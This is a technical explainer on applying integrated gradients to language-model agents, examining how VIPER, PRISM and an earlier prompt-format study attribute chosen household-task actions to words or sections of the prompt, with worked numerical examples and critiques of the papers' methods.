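# Explaining a language-model agent's action with integrated gradients over its scene description

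## How a language model chooses an action and what integrated gradients measures

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It assigns each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number called an attribution, which measures how much that part contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and a model that predicts the activity of molecules.

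Researchers have since applied integrated gradients to agents. An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action in pursuit of a goal, for instance a simulated household robot that has to heat an egg. Some agents use two models. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, turns the camera image into a written scene description. A language model then uses the description to choose the next action. All of the language model's information about the current scene comes from that text, so it makes sense to ask which words led to the action. *VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) used integrated gradients to find those words and then traced them back to regions of the image.

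An integrated-gradients explanation of an agent's action depends on both the rule that turns the language model's output into an action and the calculation that divides a score for that action among the words of the scene description.

### The agent's loop

At every step, the agent in VIPER assembles a prompt containing the goal (say, "Put candle in cart"), the current scene description, up to five past actions, and a last line, "Next Action", for the language model to fill in. The past actions serve as a memory. The camera shows only part of the room, so without a record of where it has been, the agent may return to a shelf it already found empty.

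Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, set out the whole loop for a later agent:

1. The agent receives a camera image.
2. The vision-language model describes the image in response to a fixed instruction, "Describe the scene in detail". It does not see the goal.
3. The language model compares the description with the goal and writes questions about what is missing.
4. The vision-language model answers the questions from the image.
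5. The language model merges the first description, the questions and the answers into a short final description.
6. From the goal, the history and the final description, the language model computes a probability for each action, and the agent executes one.
7. The agent adds the final description and the action to its history, and the environment returns a new image.

The questions and answers are particular to PRISM. Simpler agents go straight from the first description to the choice of action.

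Integrated gradients over the scene description covers only step 6. It doesn't explain how the text was produced. This matters more than usual in PRISM, because the language model knew the goal when it asked its questions. If "microwave" gets a high attribution, part of the reason may be that the goal influenced the model's questions and so led to the word being included in the description.

### From token probabilities to an action

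A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. An agent needs a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) considers three ways to get a policy from a language model. The model can write freely, but then the designers need a makeshift rule for text that matches no permitted action. The designers can instead attach a small new network with one output per action. They can also compute how probable each permitted action's tokens are as a continuation of the prompt.

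Carta and colleagues scored the tokens of each action, as the robotics system SayCan had done. This requires one pass through the network per action, whereas a new output network would need only one pass in total. However, scoring tokens uses only parts of the model that are already trained, and it works with any list of actions. It is also convenient for explanation, since every permitted action gets a score, including those the agent did not take.

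Write $p$ for the prompt and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the tokens of an action $a$. The probability of the whole action is a product:

$$P(a \mid p) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

PRISM uses the plain product of an action's token probabilities. Carta and colleagues add up the logarithms of those probabilities and apply a softmax over the permitted actions. This is the same as dividing each action's product by the sum of the products for all permitted actions, so the ranking doesn't change.

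The trouble is that every factor in the product is below 1, so each extra token lowers the result. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, pointed out that longer actions therefore tend to lose even where they are the more reasonable choice. Their remedy is to divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. In terms of probabilities, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P(a \mid p)^{1/n}$. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, adopted the geometric mean in a study of how much an agent depends on the wording of its prompt. They then divided by the sum over all permitted actions $b$, where $n_b$ is the number of tokens in $b$:

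$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P(a \mid p)^{1/n}}{\sum_b P(b \mid p)^{1/n_b}}$$

For VIPER, Aissi and colleagues instead print the product divided by the length, $\frac{1}{n}P(a \mid p)$, which increases the penalty on long actions rather than removing it. They say they follow Carta and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, but neither group divides the product by the length, so the formula may well be a misprint for an average of logarithms.

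The rule can change which action the model chooses. For example, one action might have two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another might have four tokens with a probability of 0.7 each.

| Rule | Two tokens at 0.5 | Four tokens at 0.7 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.24 | Short action |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.7 | Long action |
| Product divided by length | 0.125 | 0.06 | Short action |

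The two actions score almost the same under the plain product. The geometric mean puts the long action clearly ahead, while dividing the product by length puts the short one ahead by a factor of two.

Such reversals happen with real models too. Tan and colleagues list the token probabilities that the language model LLaMA-7B computes in a simulated kitchen. At one point the agent is holding an unchopped tomato and has to make a salad of chopped tomato and lettuce. The sensible move is to put the tomato on a cutting board. Tan and colleagues compare the plain product with the geometric mean per token and with a variant that divides the logarithm by the number of words. After division by the sum over all eight permitted actions, three of those actions come out as follows:

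| Action | Tokens | Product | Mean per token | Mean per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the dish | 4 | 49.0% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| Pick up the lettuce | 5 | 31.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Put the tomato on the first cutting board | 9 | 0.1% | 17.1% | 20.1% |

Each rule has a different winner, from identical token probabilities. Only the mean per word puts the cutting board first.

The mean is taken over words rather than tokens because the later pieces of a split word are nearly certain once the first has appeared. LLaMA-7B, for example, splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first piece usually has a probability between 0 and 20%, and the second then has a probability of 90 to 99%. Averaging over tokens therefore gives higher scores to actions whose words are split. In training, agents using the per-word mean learned the best policy in all four of Tan and colleagues' tasks. Agents using the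 plain product learned fast at first but suddenly collapsed in three of the four.

Correcting for length does not guarantee a better choice at a given step. In a simpler task, the agent already holds a chopped tomato and needs a bowl. The plain product gives "take the bowl" 55% and "pick up the tomato" 20%. The mean per word gives them 25% and 32%, so the agent would most likely try to pick up the tomato it already holds.

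Some agents execute the most probable action, while others, such as those of Carta and colleagues, draw an action at random according to the probabilities. Aissi and colleagues describe PRISM as executing the most probable action, but in their pseudocode it draws one. If an agent draws at random, an explanation of the most probable action may concern an action the agent never took.

### The integrated gradients formula

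The language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Let $F$ be the target score, the single number to explain, such as the log-probability of the chosen action. The gradient of $F$ with respect to one of the embedding's numbers is the rate at which $F$ would change if that number changed slightly.

The gradients at the real input can all be close to zero even when some of the words were decisive, because a network's output can flatten out. Once an action has a probability of 0.99, small changes to any one word may hardly change that probability. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which would wrongly suggest that $x$ had no effect on the output.

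Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, which is an uninformative input, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the total change in the input. For example, suppose a function of one variable has a baseline of 0 and a real input of 2, and its gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in the function's value.

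Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, who used the method to see whether a vision-language model leans on text or on an irrelevant picture, write the formula out for embeddings. Let $e_{t,k}$ be the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $t$, and $e'_{t,k}$ its value in the baseline. With $x$ for the whole input and $x'$ for the whole baseline,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,k} = (e_{t,k} - e'_{t,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial e_{t,k}} \, d\alpha, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_t = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{t,k}$$

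The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The second formula adds up the dimensions' signed scores to get one score per token. In their paper on *Inseq*, a software toolkit for such attributions, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call this aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step". The choice of method can change how important a token looks. If a token has only two dimensions, with scores of +0.9 and −0.8, the signed sum is 0.1 and the token looks unimportant, but the sum of the absolute values is 1.7 and the token looks like a major influence. Signed sums have the advantage of preserving the total, including when the scores for the pieces of a split word are added up.

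For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit as words become less important. For their baseline, Jiang and colleagues replace the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, and leave the fixed parts of the prompt unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much such choices change the result, and about the use of a straight path.

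A token that is the same in the baseline and the real input gets zero attribution, whatever its influence, because $e_{t,k} - e'_{t,k} = 0$. Suppose the baseline blanks out the scene description but keeps the goal, "heat the egg". The goal then gets zero attribution, even though the agent probably wouldn't choose "heat egg" without it. The probability of "heat egg" at the baseline is also unlikely to be near zero, because the goal alone already makes it more likely than "go to sofa". The attributions therefore divide up only the change in the target score that comes from adding the description.

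Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to test attribution methods by experiment, because a strange result could come from the model, the altered inputs or the method itself. So they argued from axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails here, as the flat function shows.
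- *Implementation invariance*: if two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions, however different they are inside. Some earlier methods, such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, and so they fail.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the target score at the real input minus the target score at the baseline, $\sum_t \mathrm{IG}_t = F(x) - F(x')$.

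Completeness follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path. It implies sensitivity, because if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that feature's score must equal the whole difference in output. Completeness also lets a reader treat the scores as shares of a total. If the log-probability of "heat egg" is −4.5 at the baseline and −0.5 with the real description, the words' scores add up to 4.

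Every smooth path from the baseline to the input yields a method with these properties, so they do not single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues added a symmetry condition to pick out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms that do identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

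Integrated gradients is also linear, which means the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions for each. Dividing the product of token probabilities by the action's length, as in VIPER's printed formula, therefore multiplies every word's attribution by the same constant, so the words' ranking by attribution does not change for a given action. Taking the geometric mean also preserves the ranking if the target score is a logarithm. However, a different scoring rule may change which action is chosen, and therefore which action is explained.

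Dividing an action's score by the sum of all actions' scores changes how the words rank by attribution. The logarithm of the policy probability is the logarithm of the action's own score minus the logarithm of the sum, so a word's attribution for the first is its attribution for the second minus its attribution for the third. A word that doubles the score of every permitted action gets a positive attribution if the target is the score of "heat egg" alone, but none if the target is the policy probability, because it doesn't favour "heat egg" over the alternatives. In the 2024 prompt study, Aissi and colleagues explain the policy probability of the most likely action, so their attributions reflect a word's effect on the other actions' scores as well as on that action's own score.

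### An egg and a microwave

In one of VIPER's successful runs the scene description places an egg in front of a microwave oven, and the agent's next action is "heat egg 1". A toy version of this step is small enough to work by hand. Let the description consist of two words, "egg" and "microwave", with strengths $e$ and $m$ that range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Let the target score for "heat egg" be

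$$F = 2em + e$$

The word "egg" alone gives $F = 1$. The word "microwave" alone gives $F = 0$, since there is nothing to heat, but it adds 2 when "egg" is also present, so the two words together give $F = 3$.

The gradient with respect to $e$ is $2m + 1$, and the gradient with respect to $m$ is $2e$. On the straight path from a baseline of zero, both strengths equal $\alpha$, so the gradients are $2\alpha + 1$ and $2\alpha$. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, these average 2 and 1. Each strength changes by 1, so the attributions are 2 for "egg" and 1 for "microwave", which add up to 3, as completeness requires. The attribution for "egg" is the 1 it contributes alone plus half of the joint bonus of 2, and the attribution for "microwave" is the other half.

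Another method is to delete each word in turn. Deletion is an intervention, a change made to the input to see what happens to the action. Deleting "egg" lowers the score from 3 to 0, and deleting "microwave" lowers it from 3 to 1. The drops add up to 5, more than the original score of 3, because each deletion removes the whole joint bonus and the sum counts it twice. Adding each word alone to an empty description gives too low a total, because "egg" adds 1, "microwave" adds 0, and the bonus never appears.

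So a word's attribution does not predict the effect of deleting it. The microwave's score is 1, but leaving it out would have twice that effect. The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the egg, "egg" gets 0 and "microwave" gets 2, because the quantity to explain is now the rise from 1 to 3.

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by cutting the path into equal steps, taking the gradient at the far end of each, and averaging. With four steps, $\alpha$ takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The score for "egg" is then 2 × 0.625 + 1 = 2.25, and the score for "microwave" is 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. The total is 3.5, about 17% too high, because the gradients in this example grow along the path and each is taken at the far end of its step. With a single step, the method uses only the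 gradient at the real input, and the scores are 3 and 2.

With $N$ steps the total here is $3 + 2/N$, so it takes 14 steps to come within 5%. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for that accuracy, but they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Jiang and colleagues used eight steps. Accuracy also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. In the egg example, taking it at the middle of each of the four steps would give exactly 2 and 1.

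Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the sum with the difference in the target score, and taking more steps if the two disagree. This check would catch the 3.5, but it would miss an error of +0.25 on "egg" together with one of −0.25 on "microwave", because the errors cancel and leave the sum at 3.

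## Text-only agents: which part of the prompt drove the action

VIPER grew out of work on agents that had no camera. The simulator writes the scene description for such an agent, so the text is accurate and only the choice of action needs explaining. Aissi and colleagues applied integrated gradients to these agents in their study of prompt wording, released in October 2024 and published in the Findings of NAACL in April 2025. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that lead to reward, teaches a language model about its environment or only about prompts in one format. They computed attributions for whole sections of the prompt, such as the goal or the list of possible actions, rather than for single words.

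### Four formats for the same state

The agents worked in two simulated environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent uses six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", to act in a grid, and reads sentences like "You see a purple box 2 steps left". TWC-Medium is the middle level of TextWorld Commonsense, a household game in which the agent has to put misplaced objects where they belong. At each step it receives a description of the room and a list of plausible actions.

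In one starting state of TWC-Medium, the goal is "clean the Kitchen" and the inventory is "You are carrying nothing". The possible actions include "close fridge" and "take clean mug from dining table", and the observation describes the furniture and what is on or in it. Aissi and colleagues wrote such states in four formats:

| Format | Layout | Order of sections |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Labelled sections on separate lines | Possible actions, goal, observation, inventory |
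| Reordered | Same as line | Goal, inventory, observation, possible actions |
| Tagged | Opening and closing tags around sections | Same as line |
| Prose | Running text | Same as line |

They assume that the formats hold the same information, meaning an ideal agent could earn the same reward with any of them. This is only roughly true in TWC-Medium, where the prose format opens with about 50 extra words, including an instruction to look for anything out of place and put it away.

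The main experiments used the language models Flan-T5 (78 million and 780 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Aissi and colleagues tested each model untrained, after training on the line format alone, and after training on all four formats. They trained for 500,000 steps per run and repeated each run with five random seeds.

### Success in one format and failure in another

In TWC-Medium, the untrained Flan-T5 models succeeded in at most 45% of attempts. After training on the line format, both sizes exceeded 90% in that format, but success fell by more than 30% when the same information was given as prose. In BabyAI-Text, switching to the tagged format caused a similar fall. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. The larger LLaMA-7B also dropped, from 90% in the line format to 72% in the reordered one. An unfamiliar format could also slow the agent down when it succeeded.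 In one example, the 780M agent looped four times between two actions before making progress.

Training on all four formats evened out the results. In TWC-Medium, the 78M agent then averaged 88%, with no statistically significant difference between formats, compared with 80% after training on the line format alone.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Prompts describing different states in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99. Prompts describing the same state in different formats averaged 0.37 to 0.47 in the Flan-T5 models and 0.50 to 0.55 in GPT-Neo. The representations therefore clustered by format, and neither kind of training changed this much.

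In their later slides, *Instruction-based planning for embodied AI with LLMs and VLMs*, Aissi, Soulier and colleagues conclude that the representations encode the prompt but not useful information about the state. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent that succeeds in over 90% of attempts must be able to tell states apart, and two vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ enough for the rest of the network to process them differently.

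### Integrated gradients by section

To find out which sections influenced the choice of action, Aissi and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They collected pairs of an observation and a goal from attempts by the agent trained on the line format.
2. They wrote each pair in a given format and found the action with the highest policy probability.
3. With the Inseq toolkit, they computed integrated gradients of that probability for every token in the prompt.
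4. In each section, they removed the 5% of tokens with the highest scores.
5. They combined the remaining scores by section and averaged the results over the pairs.

Aissi and colleagues report the results only for the 78M Flan-T5 model in TWC-Medium. Before training, the inventory had the highest attribution in the reordered format, while the possible actions had the highest in the line and tagged formats. They say the line and tagged formats agree because both present the parts of the prompt in the same order. The prose format also uses that order, but they don't report the same result for it.

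After training on the line format, the goal moved above the possible actions in the ranking for that format, but the ranking still varied in the other formats. It also still varied after training on all four formats.

### What a section's total can show

A section's total score depends on how many words it has as well as how much each word matters. In the kitchen example, the observation has 59 words, the possible actions 21, the inventory 4 and the goal 3. Adding up the scores favours the observation, while averaging them favours any short section with one influential word. Aissi and colleagues do not say whether they added or averaged the scores. Length can't easily explain why the ranking changed between formats, because each section has nearly the same words in all four. But the differences in length make it hard to conclude that the agent relied more on the goal than on the observation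 within one format.

The total also depends on how the toolkit turns the many numbers for each token into a single score. By default, Inseq takes the length of the vector of scores, which is never negative, and rescales the results to add up to one for each generated token. Aissi and colleagues do not say whether they kept these settings. If they did, the totals would not show whether a section made the action more or less likely, and small scores on filler words would add up in a long section because they could not cancel out. The rescaling would also hide the size of the effect, because the scores would add up to one whether the prompt raised the action's probability by 0.7 or 0.1.

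The *Inseq* paper explains that attribution for generated text normally yields a separate set of scores for each generated token, so an action such as "take clean mug from dining table" would have at least six sets. Inseq lets users define their own target score, such as the probability of the whole action, but the prompt study doesn't describe how it calculated attributions for whole actions.

Removing the top 5% of tokens could matter even more. Suppose three of the observation's 60 tokens identify the mug and score 0.2 each, and the other 57 score 0.005 each. The goal has three tokens that score 0.1 each. The observation's total is 0.885 and the goal's is 0.3. Removing the top 5% takes away the three mug tokens, which leaves the observation with 0.285. If the number of tokens to remove is rounded down, the goal loses none and ranks first.

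Aissi and colleagues say they removed these tokens "to eliminate perturbations caused by irrelevant tokens". That would make sense if the highest scores fell on punctuation or section labels, but they don't list the tokens they removed. Their reason would fit better if they had kept the top 5% and discarded the rest, so the description may be a slip. If they did keep only the top 5%, the observation in the example would score 0.6 and rank well ahead of the goal.

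The average attribution over many states describes a tendency. It can't explain why the agent took the mug at one step, since the goal may have been decisive in half of the states and nearly irrelevant in the other half.

### A loss that pulls the formats together

To reduce prompt overfitting, Aissi and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the training. This is a penalty that applies unless the model represents the same state in two formats more similarly than two different states in one format. Let $z_i(s)$ be the representation of state $s$ in format $i$, and let $s'$ be a different state. For formats $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

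$$\max\big(\lVert z_i(s) - z_j(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert z_i(s) - z_i(s')\rVert^2 + 1,\; 0\big)$$

averaged over states. If the kitchen state has a squared distance of 9 between its line and prose versions, but a squared distance of only 1 from some other state in the line format, the penalty is 9 − 1 + 1 = 9. It reaches zero once the distance between the two versions is smaller than the distance to the other state by at least 1.

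The agent practised acting only in the line format, but the penalty used all four formats. Aissi and colleagues applied the penalty to the representation of the prompt's first token. In Flan-T5 that representation can reflect the whole prompt, but GPT-Neo reads from left to right, so they added an initial token with access to all the later ones. Applying the penalty to the average over all tokens instead lowered success rates across the four formats from 91–97% to 66–85%.

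For the 78M model in TWC-Medium, the similarity between formats rose from 0.38 to 0.81, and the similarity between different states in one format fell from 0.99 to 0.91. So different states in the same format were still more alike, on average, than the same state in different formats. The section attributions also became more uniform across formats.

The more demanding test was a fifth format that none of the agents had met in training, with new section names and a new order:

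| Model | Trained on all four formats | Trained with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The contrastive loss also helped with questions about the environment. With it, accuracy at counting objects was 52%, compared with 25% after training on all four formats and 9% before training. The benefit was less consistent in BabyAI-Text, where the 780M agent averaged 82% across the four original formats with the contrastive loss and 85% without it.

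### An unstable policy or an unstable method

The success rates alone show that the agent trained on one format had an unstable policy. The changing attributions are less clear evidence of this instability, because they could change for other reasons.

One reason is that the target score can change between formats. Aissi and colleagues explain the most likely action in each format, so if the agent would take the mug in the line format and close the fridge in the prose format, the attributions concern two different actions. Comparing only states where the agent prefers the same action in both formats would remove this problem.

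Integrated gradients does not guarantee the same attributions for two prompts with the same meaning. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. If the probability of taking the mug rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.9 with both prompts, the attributions add up to 0.7 for each, but the goal could get most of that in one prompt and the observation in the other. This could happen because the network processes the two prompts differently, or because the straight path from the baseline passes through inputs on which the network behaves differently than it does on real prompts.

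The agent trained on all four formats succeeded about equally often in each, yet its attributions still varied. This weakens the case for a link between varying attributions and varying success. However, the success rate of the 78M version fell from an average of 88% to 77% in the fifth format. It may have learned a separate way of reading each format, as Aissi and colleagues suggest. If so, the varying attributions reflected a weakness that did not show up in the success rates on familiar formats.

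The contrastive agent had more uniform attributions and did better in the fifth format, which fits this reading. But the contrastive loss directly trains the agent to represent different formats similarly, which would probably make the gradients more alike whether or not they identify what the agent relied on. Attributions for one small model in one environment aren't enough to separate these possibilities.

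An intervention would be a better test. If the inventory has a high attribution in the reordered format and a low one in the line format, replacing "You are carrying nothing" with another inventory should change the action more often in the reordered format. Aissi and colleagues did not try this.

Later work on newer agents includes an intervention on a whole section of the prompt, but no attributions to compare it with. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one environment and tested them in others. After training in BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in an online shopping environment fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. This explanation is not obviously right, because the 3-billion-parameter model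 improved from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same kind of training.

Liu and Sjoqvist tested it in a 2026 student project at Stanford University by training the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI with and without the list, and then withholding the list:

| Model | Success with the list | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 |
| Trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 |
| Trained without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 |

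The model trained with the list lost about as much as the one trained without it, and less than the untrained model. This is evidence against a strong dependence on the list, but the experiment used only 50 test games and one training run per condition.

The same intervention would mean something different for the agents in the 2024 study. Their policy compares only permitted actions, so they would still choose from the same actions if the list were removed from the prompt. A high attribution for the list could partly reflect language models' tendency to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared in their input.

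Aissi and colleagues ended their 2024 study by naming images as the next step. In VIPER, they used images and scored individual words, which avoids comparing sections of very different lengths. With PRISM, they then raised success on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, from VIPER's 75% to 80%. They evaluated PRISM's scene descriptions by comparing them with the simulator's own text.

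## VIPER: from the chosen action to words in the scene description

VIPER, which Aissi and colleagues released in March 2025, replaces the simulator's accurate text with a description that a vision-language model writes from the camera image. An action can now go wrong because the description is wrong, or because the language model chooses badly from a correct description. The description is text, so a person can read it and often tell which happened.

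### What the text step costs

VIPER's vision-language model is Florence-2, which has only 220 million parameters. Aissi and colleagues did not train it further, and they gave it the instruction "Describe in detail the image" at every step. Florence-2 never receives the goal. The language model, Mistral-7B, then chooses the action.

Aissi and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B to imitate successful runs by a rule-based program, then trained it in the simulator with about 500,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reached about 70% success on the two simplest kinds of task and 0% on the other four.

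The test used 134 ALFWorld episodes in room layouts new to the agent. VIPER succeeded in 75% of them on average. RL4VLM, an earlier agent that chooses actions directly from images, reached 21%. Agents that read the simulator's own text ranged from 54% to 91%, but that text also lists objects the camera can't see.

To measure what the text step costs, Aissi and colleagues built an agent that receives the image in place of the description. It uses Idefics-2, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, so it is about as large as VIPER's two models together. They trained both agents by imitation only:

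| Task | VIPER, imitation only | Image-input agent, imitation only | VIPER, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Examine under a lamp | 77% | 61% | 77% |
| Clean and place | 67% | 77% | 77% |
| Heat and place | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Cool and place | 71% | 80% | 71% |
| Place two objects | 53% | 48% | 53% |
| Average | 72% | 72% | 75% |

The differences between tasks look large but rest on few episodes. The lamp task has 18 episodes, so the gap between 77% and 61% is only three episodes. The tie in the average is better evidence, and later results are consistent with it. When Aissi and colleagues re-ran the image-input agent for PRISM, it reached 69%. With Qwen3 models choosing the actions, an agent using images reached 68% and one using descriptions reached 69%.

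So describing the image in text seems to reduce performance little compared with giving the image to a model of similar size. The description can still leave out an object that the image-input agent would have used, while Mistral-7B makes up for the omission by choosing better actions from what remains. The choice of language model does matter. Replacing Mistral-7B with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model lowered VIPER's average from 72% to 57%, while replacing Florence-2 with the much larger Idefics-2 lowered it only to 70%.

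### From the action back to the words

The first attribution pass explains one action at one step:

1. The agent acts as usual, and the researcher records the description and the chosen action, such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1".
2. The researcher fixes that action as the one to explain.
3. Integrated gradients assigns a score to each token of the description.
4. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring words as the "important concepts".

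A second pass then looks for each of those words in the image.

Aissi and colleagues do not state several settings needed to repeat the first pass: the baseline, the number of steps along the path, how they merge the scores of word pieces, and how high a word must score to count as important. They describe the target as the selected action, but do not say whether they used the action's own score or its probability among the permitted actions.

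The choice of baseline matters even if the researcher only wants attributions for the description. Suppose "egg" comes from the goal and "microwave" from the description in the earlier example, where the score for "heat egg" was $2em + e$. The attribution for "microwave" is then 2 if the baseline blanks out only the description, but 1 if it blanks out the whole prompt.

The cut-off affects what a highlighted word means. A rule that keeps the top two words would always highlight two, even at steps where the description hardly influenced the action. VIPER's figures highlight one or two objects per example and print no scores, so a reader can't tell whether "microwave" accounts for half of the total score or a small fraction.

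A researcher can state these settings in a few sentences. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies integrated gradients to language models that classify a prompt as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The target is the difference between the two words' logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The calculation uses 50 steps, discards the attribution scores for the fixed instructions, and sums the rest across the embedding dimensions to get one score per token.

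### Eight decisions

The VIPER paper shows eight single decisions with their highlighted words:

| Goal | Chosen action | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Heat a cup and put it on a cabinet | Pick up cup 1 from sink 1 | cups, sink |
| Heat an egg and put it on the countertop | Take apple 1 from dining table 2 | apple |
| Heat an egg and put it in the fridge | Heat egg 1 with microwave 1 | egg, microwave |
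| Heat an apple and put it on the dining table | Heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | apple, microwave |
| Heat an apple and put it on the dining table | Close microwave 1 | cup, microwave |
| Put a candle in the toilet | Go to toilet paper hanger 1 | tissue roll |
| Put a candle in the toilet | Go to cabinet 4 | toilet |
| Put a tissue box on the toilet | Go to toilet 1 | tissue box |

In the first example, the description mentions a kitchen sink with a tap and three cups. The action is correct, and the highlighted words are "sink" and "cups" but not "tap". Aissi and colleagues take this as a sign that the description was relevant to the goal.

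However, a much simpler method would give almost the same result. Of the twelve highlighted words, eight name something in the chosen action, and two more name something in the goal. Underlining every object in the description that also occurs in the goal or the action would find those ten without any gradients. It would also underline "table" in the apple example, which the figure does not highlight. These examples are therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, although the overlap doesn't show that they are wrong, since a good agent should base its action on the objects involved.

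One of the two remaining words is "cup", at a step where the agent, which has to heat an apple, closes a microwave. The cup has no obvious bearing on that action. Its score may reflect an influence that nobody would have guessed from reading the text, or it may be noise. Deleting "cup" and checking whether the agent still closes the microwave would help to decide, but Aissi and colleagues don't report such a test.

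The other word is "tissue roll". The goal is to put a candle in the toilet, but the agent goes to the toilet paper hanger. Florence-2 described the scene correctly, so Aissi and colleagues trace the error to the language model, which they say "appears to overlook the goal". The highlighted word supports part of this account, because it suggests that the tissue roll led the agent to the hanger. But the figure highlights only words from the description, so showing that the goal had little influence would require scores for the goal as well.

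Going to the hanger may also not have been a mistake. At another step with the same goal, the agent goes to a cabinet, and Aissi and colleagues count this as sensible exploration because the candle isn't in view. The agent might have gone to the hanger to look for the candle too. The scores can't settle this because they don't measure whether an action was a good idea.

In the apple example, the agent has to heat an egg but takes an apple from the table. The description lists an apple "and other objects" but no egg. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the error began with the vision-language model. In their slides, they call this kind of error "missed egg".

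A reader can notice that the egg is missing just by comparing the description with the goal. The high score for "apple" adds little, because the action is to take the apple. The omission also does not fully explain the mistake. If no egg is in view, the agent should look elsewhere, so the language model still made an error. The image-input agent took the same apple at this step without reading any description, so the mistake can happen without an omission in the text, although that agent may also have failed to see the egg.

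Attributions would be more useful when a reader can't tell from the description alone what led to the action, for example when a long description lists 15 objects and several of them could have led to it. VIPER's descriptions are usually one or two sentences long. Aissi and colleagues state in the abstract that using text "enhances explainability", but they support this only with selected examples. They don't measure how often the highlighted words were the ones that mattered, or whether the highlighting helped anyone diagnose an error.

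### Why this action and not another

Aissi and colleagues explain why the agent favoured an action. Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the agent chose that action over a better one, and the two explanations can be quite different.

Suppose that in the egg-and-microwave example the agent could also choose "open microwave", with a score of $2m$. With both words present, "heat egg" scores 3 and "open microwave" scores 2, so the agent heats the egg. Integrated gradients is linear, so a word's attribution for the difference between the two scores is the difference between its attributions:

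| Word | For "heat egg" | For "open microwave" | For "heat egg" over "open microwave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| egg | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| microwave | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 |

"Microwave" contributes +1 to the score for the chosen action, heating the egg, but −1 to that action's margin over its rival, because it raises the score for opening the microwave by more. A figure that highlighted both words as reasons for the choice would therefore mislead a reader who wanted to know why the agent didn't open the microwave.

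Deleting "microwave" leaves the lead of "heat egg" unchanged at 1, since the scores without it are 1 and 0, even though the word's attribution is −1. The word has no effect on the lead when "egg" is present and lowers it by 2 when "egg" is absent. Integrated gradients averages over the path between those situations, which gives −1.

If the target is the log-probability of the chosen action $a$ among all permitted actions, a comparison with rivals is already partly built in. Let $F_b$ be the logarithm of action $b$'s score and $\pi(b)$ its probability. Then

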